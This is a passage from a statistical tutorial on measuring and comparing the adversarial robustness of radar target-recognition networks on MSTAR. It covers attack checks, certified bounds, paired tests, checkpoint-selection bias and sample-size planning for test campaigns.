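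A tester can also check whether the attack works at all by running it on a model with a known weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues build such a model separately for each test image:

1. Make many slightly altered copies well inside the attack limit, and a few copies exactly at the limit.
2. Pass them all through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner copies, including the original image, from those at the limit without error.
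4. Attack the original image. The copies at the limit now belong to the other class, so a harmful alteration is certain to exist.

To pass the test, an attack must succeed on at least 95% of the images and do clearly better than random guessing with the same number of tries. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed. One succeeded on only 4% of the images. Fixing an error in that attack's code and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence's accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

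Passing the test does not prove that an attack is strong. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack worked but its users gave it the wrong labels, and in the other, the test was too easy. The method suits most ATR networks because it only requires that the tester can replace the last layer.

Finally, the tester combines the results chip by chip, counting a chip as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Reporting the lowest overall accuracy instead, as Nie and colleagues did with two versions of AutoAttack, can overstate robust accuracy. If two attacks each leave 70% of the chips correct but cause errors on entirely different chips, only 40% are correct under both.

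### Making an expensive attack affordable

Chips that a fast attack has already broken need no further testing. For Attn-CNN, a tester could restrict stronger attacks to the 1,836 chips that survived PGD, or to a random sample of them if that is still too many. Suppose a stronger attack breaks 30 of 200 sampled survivors, or 15%. The corrected robust accuracy is 75.7% × 0.85 = 64.4%, with a margin of about ±4.0 points if the chips are independent. Running the stronger attack on 200 chips drawn from the whole test set would give a margin of about ±6.6 points.

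*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) proposes another way to save effort. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest class scores, or logits, that a network gives an image. The input margin is the size of the smallest alteration to the image that changes its predicted class. A model is margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins also have larger input margins. Computing the logit margin takes one pass through the network, while computing the input margin requires an attack.

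To estimate robust accuracy on 10,000 images, they attack a random 500 with FAB and find the logit margin threshold that best separates robust images from breakable ones. They then count how many of the 10,000 images the model classifies correctly with a logit margin above that threshold. They tested 32 adversarially trained models on two photograph collections and measured consistency with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two margins rank all images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The estimates were quite accurate for the 30 models with τ from 0.68 to 0.85, but poor for the other two, which had τ of 0.28 and 0.43. One of those two had 63.9% robust accuracy, among the highest in the group, so high robust accuracy does not guarantee consistency.

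For most models, the average error was already below 2 points with 300 attacked images. The gain is smaller than this suggests, because attacking 300 independent images and ignoring the rest gives an average error of about 2.3 points at 55% robust accuracy.

A tester can protect against an inconsistent model by correcting the estimate with the attacked images. Let the prediction for an image be 1 if the model classifies it correctly with a logit margin above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Then

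R̂ = average prediction over all images + average of (z − prediction) over the attacked images

The second term removes the bias of the predictions, provided the tester set the threshold on other images. The standard error is roughly √(D/n), where n is the number of attacked images and D is the share of images on which prediction and attack disagree. This assumes that the full set is much larger than n and that the two kinds of disagreement are about equally common. With 500 attacked images and 10% disagreement, the margin is ±2.8 points, compared with ±4.4 from the 500 attacks alone. With 40% disagreement it is ±5.5 points, so using the predictions makes the estimate less precise.

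None of this removes the bias of a weak attack, because the attack's outcomes set the threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues left images from a different distribution for future work, so a threshold from one radar campaign may not apply to another. They warn that training a network long after it fits its training images perfectly may destroy the consistency. The method offers little for MSTAR, because 2,425 chips are few enough to attack in full with PGD. It would be more useful on a much larger set, such as ATRNet-STAR.

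### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true value, no matter how many attacks are used. A lower bound requires a proof for each chip counted as robust that no allowed alteration changes the class the model assigns to it. Certified accuracy is the share of test chips that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. Some chips without a proof may still be robust, because the proof methods are conservative.

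Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established in 2019, provides these proofs for large networks. It turns an ordinary classifier into a new one that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the chip. Each pixel of each copy receives random normal noise with standard deviation σ. If p is a lower confidence limit for the probability that a noisy copy gets the correct class, and p is above 50%, then no alteration smaller than

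r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and r limits the L2 size of the alteration, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The tester has to sample at two levels. The first is the noise, because nobody can compute the vote over all possible noise exactly. The tester classifies N noisy copies of the chip and takes p from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, often with an error rate α of 0.1%. If all N copies get the correct class, p is α^(1/N), the same calculation as for 30 successes out of 30. With α at 0.1%, the largest radius the tester can certify is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Using too few copies understates certified accuracy, which is safer than overstating it.

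The second level of sampling is the choice of chips. The number of certified chips out of n has a binomial interval like any other count, with the same corrections for neighbouring views. Classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 chips takes 50 million passes through the network, but the sample size for this interval is still 500.

A certificate can also be wrong, with probability at most α for each chip. If L is the lower confidence limit for the share of chips that receive a certificate, then (L − α)/(1 − α) is a safe lower limit for true robust accuracy. With α at 0.1%, this correction lowers the limit by less than 0.1 percentage points.

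### Reporting a bracket

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and attacked accuracy if all three refer to the same model and threat model. With smoothing, the tester must therefore attack the voting classifier, not the network inside it. A report can then give a bracket from the lower confidence limit of certified accuracy to the upper confidence limit of attacked accuracy. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, the bracket contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

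Suppose a tester has 500 independent chips and an L2 limit of 0.5. Smoothing certifies 300 of them (60%), and 375 (75%) survive every attack tried. The lower Wilson limit for 60% is 55.6% and the upper limit for 75% is 78.6%, so the bracket is 23 points wide. About 8 of those points come from sampling, and the other 15 come from the gap between proof and attack. Collecting more chips can reduce only the sampling part, so narrowing the gap requires a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

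The lower end is hard to obtain for the usual radar threat models. Attn-CNN's limit allows every pixel of a 128 × 128 chip to change by 8/255, for a total L2 size of 8/255 × √16,384, or about 4.0. Certifying this radius requires σ to be above 1, even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the correct class. The noise's standard deviation would then exceed the whole brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the noise would hide the vehicle. Scatterers raise a similar problem, since a single one had an average L2 size of 2.87 in the experiments by Peng and colleagues.

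Formal verification, which analyses a network's calculations directly, can handle L∞ limits without adding noise. But Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit for exact methods at about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. One layer with eight channels at full chip resolution already has 131,000. Faster methods are more conservative and may leave many robust chips without a proof. The software can also contain errors, and Talluri mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

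Without a certificate, a tester can defend only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For Attn-CNN, with the earlier allowance for correlation within 30° sectors, the tester can claim a robust accuracy of at most 79.5% for these vehicles at this attack limit. The lower end of the confidence interval, 71.9%, applies only to accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack.

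## Comparing defences and picking the best one on the same test images

Researchers mostly use robust accuracy to decide which of two models is better. Comparing two models avoids some of the problems with judging one model's figure alone, because both are tested on the same vehicles, ground and radar. If the attack misses harmful alterations, both figures will be too high, but the comparison is still fair if they are too high by the same amount.

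Wickramasinghe and colleagues made such a comparison when they pruned Attn-CNN to fit it onto smaller hardware. They removed groups of parameters that contributed little relative to the computation they required, then trained the rest on attacked chips for ten more epochs (passes through the training set). This cut the arithmetic per chip by 79% and left clean accuracy unchanged at 97.57%. Robust accuracy fell from 75.71% (1,836 of the 2,425 chips) to 74.06% (1,796), a difference of 40 chips.

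If the two figures came from separate, independent sets of chips, their variances would add up:

SE = √( R̂₁(1 − R̂₁)/n + R̂₂(1 − R̂₂)/n ) = √( 0.184/2,425 + 0.192/2,425 ) = 0.0125

The gap of 1.65 points is then 1.3 standard errors. Two equally robust models would differ by at least that much in nearly one test in five. But both models were tested on the same chips, so this formula leaves out useful information. Most chips are either easy for both models or hard for both, and these chips don't help show which model is better.

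### McNemar's test

Discordant chips are those that one model classifies correctly under attack and the other does not. Let b be the number that only the unpruned model gets right, and c the number that only the pruned model gets right. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of test chips, because all other chips contribute equally to both models' accuracy.

If the models are equally robust, each discordant chip is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. Then b follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and probability ½, so its variance is (b + c)/4. Because b − c equals 2b − (b + c), its variance is four times as large, or b + c. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives McNemar's test:

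z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. One method fixes eight of the other's errors and breaks one correct answer, and the two agree on the remaining 11. The test uses only the nine items on which they differ. Nine fair coin flips would split 8–1 or more unevenly with probability 20/512, so the p-value is 0.039.

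With few discordant images, the tester should compute the binomial probability exactly. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, does so below 25 discordant pairs. Above that, it uses the normal approximation with a correction that subtracts 1 from |b − c|. When the p-value is close to 0.05, the choice of test can decide whether a difference counts as significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison of two language models with a p-value of 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one.

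For Attn-CNN, b − c is 40, so z exceeds 1.96 only if

b + c < (40/1.96)² ≈ 417

or about 396 with the correction. Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not give the number of discordant chips. From the two accuracies alone, it could be anything from 40 to 1,218. If the two models' successes were unrelated, about 912 chips would be discordant, and z would be 1.3, the same as for independent samples.

Results on photographs suggest roughly how many discordant chips to expect. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two checkpoints (saved states of one network during training) under 20-step PGD. With ordinary adversarial training, 10.2% of test images went from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right, so 13.5% were discordant. The same share of 2,425 chips would be about 328, giving a z of 2.2. But pruning may change a network more than further training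 does, so the true number could well be above 417. Wickramasinghe and colleagues could settle this by publishing both outcomes for each chip.

The tester pairs results by chip, not by attacked image, because PGD has to be run separately against each model. Alterations designed for the unpruned network might fail on the pruned one and make it look more robust than it is. If the attack starts from random points, two runs against the same model can also disagree on some chips. Wickramasinghe and colleagues avoided this by starting from the unaltered chip.

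### What clustering does to the verdict

McNemar's test assumes that discordant chips are independent, but pruning may weaken the network for a whole range of viewing angles. Let Dᵢ be the unpruned model's wins minus its losses in sector i. A version of the test that allows for this is

z = (sum of Dᵢ) / √(sum of Dᵢ²)

With one chip per sector, Dᵢ² is 1 for a discordant chip and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to McNemar's. If wins and losses come in runs, the squares are larger and z is smaller.

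The table again uses 30° sectors of about 20 chips and gives the 40-chip gap in standard errors. Here ρ is the correlation between the win-or-loss results of chips in the same sector, rather than between one model's outcomes.

| Discordant chips | Independent chips | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 328 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 417 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
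| 912 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With 328 discordant chips, an average correlation of only 0.014 is enough to bring z below 1.96. The correlation should be weaker for differences than for single outcomes, because a sector that is hard for both models cancels out. In Hong and colleagues' smartphone data, pairing removed part of the clustering effect but left much of it. Treating each person as a cluster multiplied the standard error of one classifier's score by about five, and that of the difference between two classifiers by about three (from 0.004 to 0.013).

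A nonsignificant difference would not show that pruning is harmless. Wickramasinghe and colleagues wanted to preserve robustness, and they allowed a loss of up to 5% of the original figure, or 3.8 points. Hong and colleagues describe a test suited to this aim, the noninferiority test, which checks whether a one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss is smaller than the allowed margin. With 328 independent discordant chips, the limit is 1.65 + 1.645 × 0.75 = 2.9 points, so the pruned model passes. It still passes with ρ up to about 0.1 but fails at 0.2, where the limit is 4.3 points. The same data may therefore show neither that pruning reduces robustness nor that the loss is below 3.8 points.

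### What "±" over three seeds measures

Many papers report a "±" that doesn't account for the choice of test images. Shaya gives ConvNeXt-Small's clean accuracy on MSTAR as 99.1 ± 0.1. Shaya trained the network three times with different seeds, tested each version on the same 3,203 chips, and took the standard deviation of the three scores, so the 0.1 measures how much accuracy varies between training runs.

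For 99.1% on 3,203 independent chips, the Wilson interval is 98.7% to 99.4%, more than three times as wide as ±0.1. Shaya correctly labels the ±0.1 as a standard deviation, but a reader could mistake it for a margin of error. It is also a rough estimate, because with three runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the observed value to six times it.

When the claim is about the average accuracy of a training method, both sources of variation count. For S training runs tested on the same n chips, the variance of the average score is roughly

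Var = σ²_seed / S + σ²_chip / n

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_chip describes how much chips differ in difficulty. More seeds shrink only the first term. Even a hundred training runs would leave the uncertainty from the chips untouched.

An operator comparing two fixed networks needs no new seeds, but a researcher who claims that pruning reduces robustness is describing a method, and has to train, prune, retrain and attack both models again with new seeds. Each repetition gives one difference in robust accuracy. With five repetitions, the 95% margin for the mean difference on these chips is 2.78 times the standard deviation of the differences divided by √5. A standard deviation of 1 percentage point would give a margin of ±1.2 points.

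Other results from Wickramasinghe and colleagues show why this is needed. A version of Attn-CNN pruned for speed reached 77.61%, which they call "even better than the unpruned version". It classified 46 more chips correctly than the original. If each pruned version differed from the original on 400 chips, both the 40-chip fall and the 46-chip rise would be significant under McNemar's test. Both results could be right for those particular networks, but they cannot both describe the general effect of pruning. A third version, pruned harder for a smaller device, scored 70.76%.

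Differences in training settings or network can also be mistaken for an effect of the defence. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained with different weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) reached the same clean accuracy but different robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared their defence, which scored 89.6% under PGD, with a published score of 80.9% for another defence. Sampling error is far too small to explain this gap of almost 9 points. But they used ResNet50, a larger network than the ResNet18 used for the other defence, so the gap reflects both the defence and the network.

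### The best of ten

Developers usually train several versions and report the best. If they use the test chips to choose it, its reported score is too high, just as the worst class in a table looks too weak. For ten equally good models with independent scores, the best score is again too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations.

The versions share their test chips, so a lucky draw of easy chips raises all the scores together and does not affect which version wins. Only the chips on which the versions disagree matter. If D is the share of discordant chips between two typical versions, the difference between their scores has variance D/n, and each version contributes half of it. The winner therefore beats the average of the ten by about

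1.54 · √( D / 2n )

With 2,425 chips and D at 13.5%, this is 0.8 points. If the versions' errors were unrelated, it would be 1.3 points. On a test set of 500 chips, the two figures would be 1.8 and 3.0 points. A developer who tries ten versions of a new defence, keeps the best and compares it with a single run of the old one can therefore expect to measure a gain even if the new defence is no better.

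Some of the winner's lead is real if the versions differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 point because of their seeds, and D is again 13.5%. The winner then leads the average by about 1.7 points, of which 1.4 would remain on fresh chips from the same population. An operator who fields that exact network keeps the 1.4 points, but a researcher would be wrong to credit any of the lead to the training method, because the next training run will on average score no better than the ten did.

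Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the defence on a validation set, which is set aside from the training data, and using the test set only once. Shaya did this with 10% of the training chips. Wickramasinghe and colleagues mention a validation set for comparing pruned versions, but they list only 2,747 training and 2,425 test chips and do not say where the validation chips came from.

### Robust overfitting

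Adversarial training makes it especially tempting to choose a checkpoint on the test set. With ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, so the last checkpoint is a safe choice. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training on the photograph collection CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, produced robust test accuracy that peaked at 56.8% about halfway through and fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

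They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four image collections they tried. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, robust accuracy fell by 23 points at a limit of 4/255. This drop is hard to detect from clean accuracy. Lee and Chung found that, of the test images that lost their robustness late in training, the final network still classified more than 95% correctly without an attack.

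Robust overfitting probably affects radar networks with Attn-CNN's settings, although the evidence comes from photographs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that this overfitting is mild at an attack limit of 2/255 and worse at larger limits such as 8/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a newer training algorithm does not remove it.

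A developer who watches test accuracy during training will want to keep the checkpoint where it peaks. Rice and colleagues found that this had distorted comparisons between defences. The reported robust accuracy of 56.6% for TRADES, a version of adversarial training, came from the checkpoint with the best test score. Many researchers took this figure as a clear advance over training with PGD, but robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end. When they picked the best checkpoint for plain PGD training, with the same network and attack, it reached 57.7%. They concluded that stopping early could match the gains of nearly all the newer methods.

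These gaps are several times larger than the sampling error on 10,000 test images, so confidence intervals would not have revealed that the ranking depended on which checkpoint each author had reported. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting results for every method at both the checkpoint chosen on validation images and the last checkpoint. Its own method, BETA-AT, is about level with its rivals in the first comparison and well ahead in the second, because it is not subject to robust overfitting.

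Choosing a checkpoint on validation images lowers robust accuracy only slightly if there are enough of them. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, stopped at the best validation score and got 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. On MSTAR, setting aside 10% of the training chips leaves about 275 for validation, and robust accuracy measured on so few has a standard error of about 2.6 points. This error may lead the developer to pick a slightly worse checkpoint, but it does not inflate the test score. The developer should set aside whole sectors of viewing angle, because leakage between neighbouring chips could hide overfitting.

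### Seven MSTAR scores within one percentage point

Researchers also reuse test chips across papers. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* lists nine published clean accuracies on MSTAR from 2014 to 2023. The first two are 84.66% and 92.3%, and the seven from 2016 onward lie between 99.09% and 99.92%. The table converts these seven into error counts for both versions of the test set.

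| Year | Accuracy | Errors in 2,425 chips | Errors in 3,203 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 99.13% | 21 | 28 |
| 2017 | 99.09% | 22 | 29 |
| 2018 | 99.92% | 2 | no match |
| 2019 | 99.79% | 5 | no match |
| 2020 | 99.55% | 11 | no match |
| 2021 | 99.88% | 3 | 4 |
| 2023 | 99.84% | 4 | 5 |

"No match" means no whole number of errors gives that percentage. Wang and colleagues confirm that the 2016 procedure used 2,425 test chips, and all seven scores fit that number. The difference between 99.13% and 99.09% is one chip in either version. The 2018 network combined four views of a vehicle for each decision, so its score cannot be compared with the others.

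Of the other six networks, the best three made three, four and five errors, differences too small for any statistical test to separate. Even a perfect network would differ from the one with five errors on only five chips, giving an exact p-value of 0.0625. This test set therefore cannot show that any network has better clean accuracy than these three. The difference between 22 errors and three, however, is significant if the chips are independent.

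Picking the best version on the test images could by itself produce differences like those between the top results. If ten versions of a network each make five errors on average, on unrelated chips, the best of the ten will make about two, which raises accuracy from 99.79% to 99.92%. Real versions make errors on many of the same chips, so the effect would be smaller, but classifying one or two more chips correctly is enough to report a new record.

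Reuse may do less harm than this suggests. Rice and colleagues found that picking the best checkpoint on the CIFAR-10 test set gained only 0.2 points, and they cite earlier work with a similar result for ordinary training. However, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy is well below 100% on both CIFAR-10 and MSTAR, but MSTAR has fewer chips, so picking the best version inflates each reported score more through luck.

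### Stopping a comparison early

Fresh images would solve the problem of reuse, but they are expensive. Catlin, Bauer and colleagues (1999), in *System comparison procedures for automatic target recognition systems*, proposed a sequential test, which lets testers stop collecting as soon as the evidence is clear. They based it on a method by the statistician Abraham Wald. In Wald's version for two success rates, the tester proceeds as follows:

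1. Choose the smallest advantage worth detecting, for example that system A wins 60% of discordant images instead of 50%.
2. Start a score at zero and run both systems on each new image. Ignore the image if they agree.
3. If A wins, add ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to the score. If A loses, add ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22.
4. Stop and declare A better if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α). Stop and declare no such advantage if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

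Here α is the accepted risk of a false win and β the risk of missing a real one. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the test stops when the score reaches 2.89 or falls to −2.25. This takes an average of about 118 discordant images if A really wins 60% of them and about 98 if the systems are equal. A one-sided test with a fixed sample and the same risks needs about 210. If 13.5% of images are discordant, the fixed-sample test needs about 1,560 images in total, while the sequential test needs an average of about 870 or fewer.

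Catlin and colleagues applied their procedure to different configurations of a real ATR system and found it a useful alternative to comparing confidence intervals, particularly when data are expensive. To compare more than two systems, they combined it with a stepwise form of Bonferroni's correction.

The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance. Running an ordinary 5% test at five points during the collection, and stopping at the first significant result, gives about a 14% chance of declaring a difference between equal systems. Wald's calculation also assumes independent images. Successive chips from a flight around one vehicle show it from nearly the same angle, so a short run of wins on one side of the vehicle could end the test too soon. On MSTAR, where the chips already exist, stopping early saves only computing time, which can still be worthwhile if the attack is slow and the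 tester takes the chips in random order.

### Small gains on several datasets

Researchers who propose a defence sometimes accept that a gain of 1 or 2 points on one test set proves little, but point out that the gain recurs on every dataset they tried. This argument is reasonable because, if two defences are equally good, luck should favour each about equally often. The chance that the same defence wins six out of six independent comparisons is then 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%.

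Wickramasinghe and colleagues make six such comparisons for pruning, testing three networks on both MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images with 4,006 test chips.

| Network | Change on MSTAR | Change on FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | −1.65 points | −2.54 points |
| AlexNet | −1.48 points | −0.12 points |
| Two-Stream | −0.45 points | −0.65 points |

Robust accuracy fell in all six comparisons, though the smallest fall was only five images. The six results are not fully independent, because the three networks share their test chips in each dataset. If pruning tends to harm the same chips in all three networks, the evidence is closer to two comparisons than to six, and two comparisons of equally robust methods would point the same way half the time. However, most engineers would expect a small loss from removing parts of a network, so less evidence is needed to believe there is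 one. The table makes it fairly likely that this kind of pruning usually reduces robustness, but it does not show that the reduction for Attn-CNN is 1.65 points.

Agreement between datasets protects only against errors that vary from one dataset to the next. If an author picks the best checkpoint for the new defence and the last checkpoint for the old one, robust overfitting will favour the new defence on every dataset. An attack that works poorly against one of the defences will also favour that defence on every dataset.

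## Planning how many images, vehicles and campaigns a claim needs

A tester who decides beforehand how precise or certain the answer must be can solve the interval formulas for the number of independent images needed. The next step is to work out how many chips, flights and vehicles would supply that many.

### From a claim to a number of independent images

Suppose the claim is an estimate with a stated margin d. The planner sets the normal margin equal to d and solves for n:

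n = z² · R(1 − R) / d²

For a robust accuracy of 75% and a margin of ±5 points, this gives 1.96² × 0.1875 / 0.05², or about 288 independent images per class. A margin of ±2 points requires about 1,800. The planner has to guess R before the test, and the cautious guess is 50%, which raises the 288 to 384. If the intervals for all ten classes must hold at once, Bonferroni's correction raises z to 2.81 and the 288 to about 590. These figures use the normal approximation, so a planner with small classes can add the extra 10–15% that Ross estimated conventional interval methods need.

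A requirement is a different claim: that robust accuracy exceeds a minimum R₀. The planner chooses α, the risk of passing a model whose accuracy is only R₀, and β, the risk of failing a model whose accuracy is really some higher value R₁. Power is 1 − β, and

n = [ z_α · √(R₀(1 − R₀)) + z_β · √(R₁(1 − R₁)) ]² / (R₁ − R₀)²

At 95% one-sided confidence z_α is 1.645, and at 80% power z_β is 0.842. With these values, showing that a model exceeds 70% when its true accuracy is 75% takes about 500 independent images. The model has to get at least 368 of the 500 right (73.6%), because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 70% would score a little above 70% nearly half the time. The number of images depends most on the distance between R₀ and R₁. If the true accuracy is 80%, 119 images are enough, but if it is 72%, the test needs about 3,200.

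Sequential testing can shorten such a test. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives an example in which a sequential test of a failure rate ended after 11 runs, where a fixed-size test needed 50. The system failed four of the 11 runs, and a less clear-cut result would have needed more runs.

When developers expect almost no errors, the planner can ask for an unbroken run of successes. Its length comes from turning round the earlier bound for a perfect score, Rⁿ = 5%:

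n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Rounded up, this gives 29 straight successes for a claim of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Reliability engineers use the same calculation for hardware. ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example* uses a lower confidence of 90% and requires 11 units without a failure to demonstrate 80% reliability.

A single unlucky chip fails a good model in this kind of test. To allow one failure, the planner looks for the smallest n at which

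Rⁿ + n · Rⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − R) ≤ 0.05

For a claim of 90% accuracy, allowing one failure raises the number of images needed from 29 to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61. A model with a true accuracy of 99% passes 92% of the time with one failure allowed in 46 images, compared with 75% with none allowed in 29. The tester has to choose the rule before starting. If the tester plans for 29 images, sees one failure and then extends the test to 46, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 7% chance of passing instead of 5%.

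### From independent images to chips

The planner then multiplies this number by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to allow for the similarity between neighbouring views. The table assumes chips 1° apart in arcs of m = 10, so a full circle around a vehicle has 360 chips in 36 arcs. With an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7.

| Claim for one class | Independent images | Chips | Full circles |
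|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, within ±10 points | 72 | 270 | 1 |
| 75%, within ±5 points | 288 | 1,070 | 3 |
| 75%, within ±2 points | 1,800 | 6,660 | 19 |
| Above 70%, if truly 80% | 119 | 440 | 2 |
| Above 70%, if truly 75% | 500 | 1,850 | 6 |
| Above 90%, no failures | 29 | 110 | 1 |
| Above 90%, one failure | 46 | 170 | 1 |
| Above 95%, no failures | 59 | 220 | 1 |
| Above 99%, no failures | 299 | 1,110 | 4 |

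A margin of ±5 points requires 1,070 chips, grouped into 107 arcs. The single-vehicle classes in the MSTAR test set have 195 to 274 chips each, fewer than the 288 that this margin would require even if every chip were independent.

These estimates depend on the assumed ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the ±5-point claim would require about 550 chips, and if it were 0.5, nearly 1,600. Anyone with the MSTAR chips and a trained network could estimate ρ from the outcomes for individual chips, without any new flights. Until someone does, a planner can use an approach from clinical trials. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* finds the best design under the largest plausible values of ρ and the variances, so the budget is still sufficient if the true values are smaller.

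### The ceiling from one flight circle

Getting the missing chips by sampling the same circle more densely hardly helps, because the circle still has only 36 arcs of 10°. ρ also stays about the same, since it is the average correlation across an arc of fixed width.

| Chips per arc | Chips in the circle | Worth in independent images | Margin at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | ±14.1 points |
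| 2 | 72 | 55 | ±11.4 |
| 5 | 180 | 82 | ±9.4 |
| 10 | 360 | 97 | ±8.6 |
| 20 | 720 | 107 | ±8.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 120 | ±7.7 |

The last row shows the ceiling, 36/0.3 = 120. Doubling the chips from 360 to 720 narrows the margin by less than half a point, and no chip density brings the margin down to ±5 points.

Limiting the number of independent images also limits power, so a test with at most 120 of them has only about a 32% chance of showing that a model with a true accuracy of 75% exceeds 70%. The same problem occurs in trials that randomise whole clinics. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* shows that with five clusters in each arm, a trial cannot reach 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation once ρ exceeds 0.079, even with infinitely many patients per cluster. In a worked case from *Sample size determination for external pilot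 cluster randomised trials*, 14 clusters of 100 people with a ρ of 0.10 estimate a proportion near 50% to within ±10 points. With 1,400 independent people, the margin would be ±2.6 points.

A planner can check for the ceiling before booking any flights. If a claim needs n independent images and K arcs are available, each arc has to supply

m = n(1 − ρ) / (K − nρ)

chips. If K is no larger than nρ, the claim is out of reach at any density. For ±5 points, nρ is 86. Three circles (108 arcs) would need about 9 chips per arc, or 1,010 in all, but four circles would need only 3.5 per arc, or about 500. One more circle halves the number of chips. Planners of medical trials often can't make this trade, and *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes studies that had to make do with the general practices willing to take part.

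The extra circles help only if their results can differ from the first. A second flight around the same parked tank an hour later would mostly repeat the same strong and weak arcs, so the added circles should be flown around other vehicles of the same type, or at least around the same vehicle on another day and on different ground.

### Where to spend the money

Campaigns, vehicles, arcs and images each add a term to the variance equal to that level's σ² divided by its number of units. Adding one unit to a level that has N units removes 1/(N + 1) of that level's term. A second vehicle therefore halves the vehicle term, while a 275th image removes 1/275 of the image term. This is why money usually goes first to the level with the fewest units, even though those units cost the most.

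Let c be the cost of one more unit at a given level. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

number of units ∝ σ / √c, and money spent on the level ∝ σ · √c

In an invented price list for testing one vehicle type, a campaign costs 100 units of money, each vehicle 10, each pass 1 and each chip 0.01 for processing, labelling and running the attack. A pass is one flight past a vehicle and covers a 30° arc. The standard deviations are the illustrative ones used for Attn-CNN's test: 5 points for campaigns, 8 for vehicles, 19 for arcs and 37 for single images. With these figures, the rule puts 51% of the money into campaigns, 26% into vehicles, 19% into passes and 4% into chips, with about 20 chips per pass.

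The table compares four ways of spending about 400 units, with different vehicles in each campaign. The last column repeats the calculation with 15 points because 5 is probably too low for campaigns.

| Campaigns | Vehicles | Passes | Chips | Margin, campaign SD 5 | Margin, campaign SD 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 27,800 | ±21.4 points | ±35.0 points |
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 2,880 | ±11.3 | ±29.9 |
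| 2 | 10 | 80 | 1,600 | ±9.7 | ±21.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 360 | ±11.2 | ±19.6 |

The plan with by far the most chips has the widest margin in both columns. Two campaigns are best if campaigns differ little, and three are best if they differ a lot. Choosing three when two would be better adds 1.5 points to the margin, but choosing one when three would be better adds about 10, so a planner who is unsure should lean towards more campaigns. The calculations assume that the standard deviations are known.

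Chips take so little of the budget that there is room for a stronger attack. If a slower attack made each chip ten times as expensive, the best achievable margin would widen by only about 8%. The stronger attack is worth that increase because it removes an upward bias that more images cannot reduce.

### Sample sizes from pilot data

A planner who has some data already can skip the guess about ρ. Hong and colleagues estimate the variance from a pilot test with the cluster-robust formula and put it straight into the sample-size calculation:

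N = (z_α + z_β)² · V / (R₁ − R₀)²

N is the total number of images, and V is the squared standard error from the pilot multiplied by the pilot's number of images, so V already includes the effect of clustering. Dividing N by the average cluster size gives the number of clusters. The formula was accurate in simulations. For a target power of 80%, it gave 71 clusters of 100 observations, and 80.2% of the tests succeeded. With a fifth fewer clusters, 71.2% succeeded.

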